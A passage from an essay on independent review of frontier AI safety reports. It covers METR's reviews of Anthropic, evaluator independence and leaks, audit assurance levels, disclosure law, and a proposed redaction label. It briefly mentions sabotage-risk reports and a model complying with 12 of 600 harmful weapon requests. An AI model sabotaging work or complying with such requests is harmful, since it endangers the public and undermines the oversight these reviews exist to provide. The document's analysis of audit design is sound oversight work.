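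Cotra accepts that limited time and the protection of trade secrets rule out complete transparency. METR's own report on its investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had a methodology appendix but left out the prompts and code. Cotra still thinks a careful reader of that report could interpret the findings about as well as its authors.

The argument is strongest for broad judgements such as METR's on acceleration. A claim like 12 of 600 is precise enough to verify, and publishing the 600 transcripts would do more harm than good. But the developer's main claim is that its model is safe to release. To judge that, readers need evidence about how the prompts were chosen and how strong the attacks were, and the developer could publish most of it.

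The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes a related point. A company can truthfully announce that six evaluators have badges, laptops and desks in its offices without telling the public anything more about the safety of its models. The announcement becomes useful when the evaluators publish something that others can examine. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, similarly said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes.

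A legislature could compel a company to disclose a full report. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic and read the full report. Legislators would then know what METR knew, although the public might still have to take their word for it.

### Independence and leaks

Anthropic says that evaluators need expertise and independence, and should not own shares in the company they evaluate. METR meets that standard better than a paid auditor would. It took no payment for the acceleration assessment, and says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and can't take donations from employees of the leading ones. But it uses large amounts of free access to the companies' models and needs their permission to do its work at all. Reuters reports that experts are concerned that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers.

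Relying on a few organisations increases the risk that reviewers become too cautious about criticising the companies that invite them. METR's *Updates* lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. A reviewer who has read the last report will notice what has changed in the next one, but an organisation that does so much of its work with one company would lose a lot if that company stopped inviting it. Reviews such as the one in May 2026, which rejected the company's evidence, are the best sign so far that METR has not become too cautious.

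Trusted reviewers can also leak. In a post about its confidentiality rules, METR (2026) describes six levels of secrecy. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. In August, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers had stolen a key for using public models. In May, others probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security.

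The companies want further protection. According to Reuters, the measures under discussion include having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once. Both would reduce the risk of leaks, but staff may speak less openly to an evaluator when a colleague is watching, and an evaluator who sees only one company has nothing to compare it with. A rule against carrying documents between companies would protect the same secrets and still let evaluators compare companies.

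### Assurance levels

Independent reviews can deserve very different amounts of trust. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a paper from AVERI, the non-profit that took part in the double-blind tests, proposes a scale of four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4. At AAL-1, auditors study a particular system for a limited time and rely considerably on what the company gives them. At AAL-2, they see more non-public information, rely less on the company's claims and look at the organisation as a whole. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are meant to be reliable even if the company is trying to deceive the auditors, and AAL-4 involves continuous verification. AVERI recommends AAL-1 as the baseline for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them.

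For the 12 of 600, the levels might differ in how the auditor looks for unreported runs. An AAL-1 auditor would ask the developer whether there were any. An AAL-2 auditor would also read the job logs and interview the engineers. At the higher levels, the auditor would have to consider that the developer might have edited the logs and coached the engineers, and would need evidence the developer doesn't control, such as records from the cloud company.

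By this standard, METR's work at Anthropic covered much more private information than a basic audit would. It would not reach AAL-3, because Anthropic supplied the records and could refuse requests.

An assurance checklist is an inexpensive way to strengthen a lower-level audit. For its 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report, METR listed the assumptions its assessment would depend on and asked the company to confirm them in writing. This helps because a company takes a greater risk by lying in a signed answer than by failing to mention something. METR published the questions but could not publish the answers.

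### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish certain safety documents. Developers may redact these where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The act also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith.

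A developer can obey the redaction rule without telling readers whether its conclusion depends on the hidden material. The rule also covers only documents that developers publish to comply with the act. It doesn't govern what a company removes from an outside reviewer's report, so METR had to negotiate the right to describe Anthropic's redactions.

Companies that sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI give the EU's AI Office their full safety reports on models with systemic risk, with redactions only where national security law requires them. They also publish summaries if and to the extent that this is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may leave out anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The code doesn't require them to mark these omissions, so readers can't tell whether a summary is complete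 or heavily cut.

The AI Office gets more information than a Californian regulator would find in a published report, but Californian readers can tell more about what is missing.

### A redaction that outsiders can check

The first published example of a reviewed redaction is still the best one. Anthropic gave METR both the full and the redacted version of its 2025 sabotage report and asked it to comment publicly on the redactions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers the scope of the redactions, the stated reasons for them, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether any of the hidden material affected METR's disagreements with the report.

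The cuts were small and covered topics such as how Anthropic filters training data and how its models differ. METR confirmed that the public version marked every cut where it occurred, and it thought the cuts were justified on balance. The only redactions material to its assessment concerned how much more computing power had gone into Claude Opus 4 than into an earlier model, and how Opus 4 differed from Opus 4.1. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added a statement that it had shared this information with the reviewers, so readers at least knew what kind of evidence was missing.

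A developer can turn this into a standard form. In the invented example, suppose that the report has a section on one kind of weapon, which the developer wants to hide. The section could be replaced by a label like this:

```
[Redaction 4 of 9
 Type: results for one topic, 40 requests
 Reason: would show attackers where the model is weakest
 Does "below 3%" depend on it? Yes
 Reviewer: has read the original and agrees with the reason
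 Commitment: 9f2c...]
```

Readers can use the number to check that they have seen every label. A reviewer who has read both versions should also confirm that the developer marked every cut. The same form also works for evidence that never appeared in the report, such as an internal survey that the developer only summarised.

Both sides should agree on a list of types and reasons before the review begins, because a description written afterwards may be too revealing to publish. "Trade secret" is too broad to be useful. Readers would learn much more from "amount of computing power used in training", which would still reveal very little to a competitor.

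Readers can sometimes calculate whether a conclusion depends on hidden material by treating the hidden rows like missing grades. The developer's claim requires fewer than 18 compliant answers in total. With 12 visible compliant answers and five hidden rows, the total is at most 17, so the claim holds whatever the five rows contain. If the developer instead hides the 40 requests about the weapon, and the other 560 include one compliant answer, the total could be anything from 1 to 41, so the claim depends entirely on the hidden rows. The developer also has to check that readers can't work out the hidden results from the rest of the report. If the report gives the total of 12 anywhere, readers can subtract the one visible compliant answer and learn that the model complied with 11 of the 40 hidden requests.

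No such calculation is possible for a broader judgement, but the reviewer can give two verdicts, one based on all the evidence and one based only on the public evidence. METR came close to this in May, when it said the published evidence alone would probably have led it to disagree. If the verdicts match, readers can check the reasoning themselves, and if not, they know how much they are taking on trust.

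The last item on the label is a salted commitment to the original passage. It lets a regulator or court that later obtains the passage confirm that the developer hasn't rewritten it. It also makes it easier to enforce a duty to keep the original, like the one in SB 53. The salt is essential because many redacted passages are short enough that a reader could otherwise guess them and check the guesses against the commitment.

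The developer should also set a date for reviewing each redaction. A dangerous method may have to stay secret indefinitely, but a training technique often loses its commercial value within a few years, and a weakness can be disclosed once the developer has fixed it. Anthropic already sets deadlines for revealing the software flaws behind its published hashes. A similar deadline for a redacted safety report would let outsiders eventually check whether the hidden evidence supported what the reviewer said.
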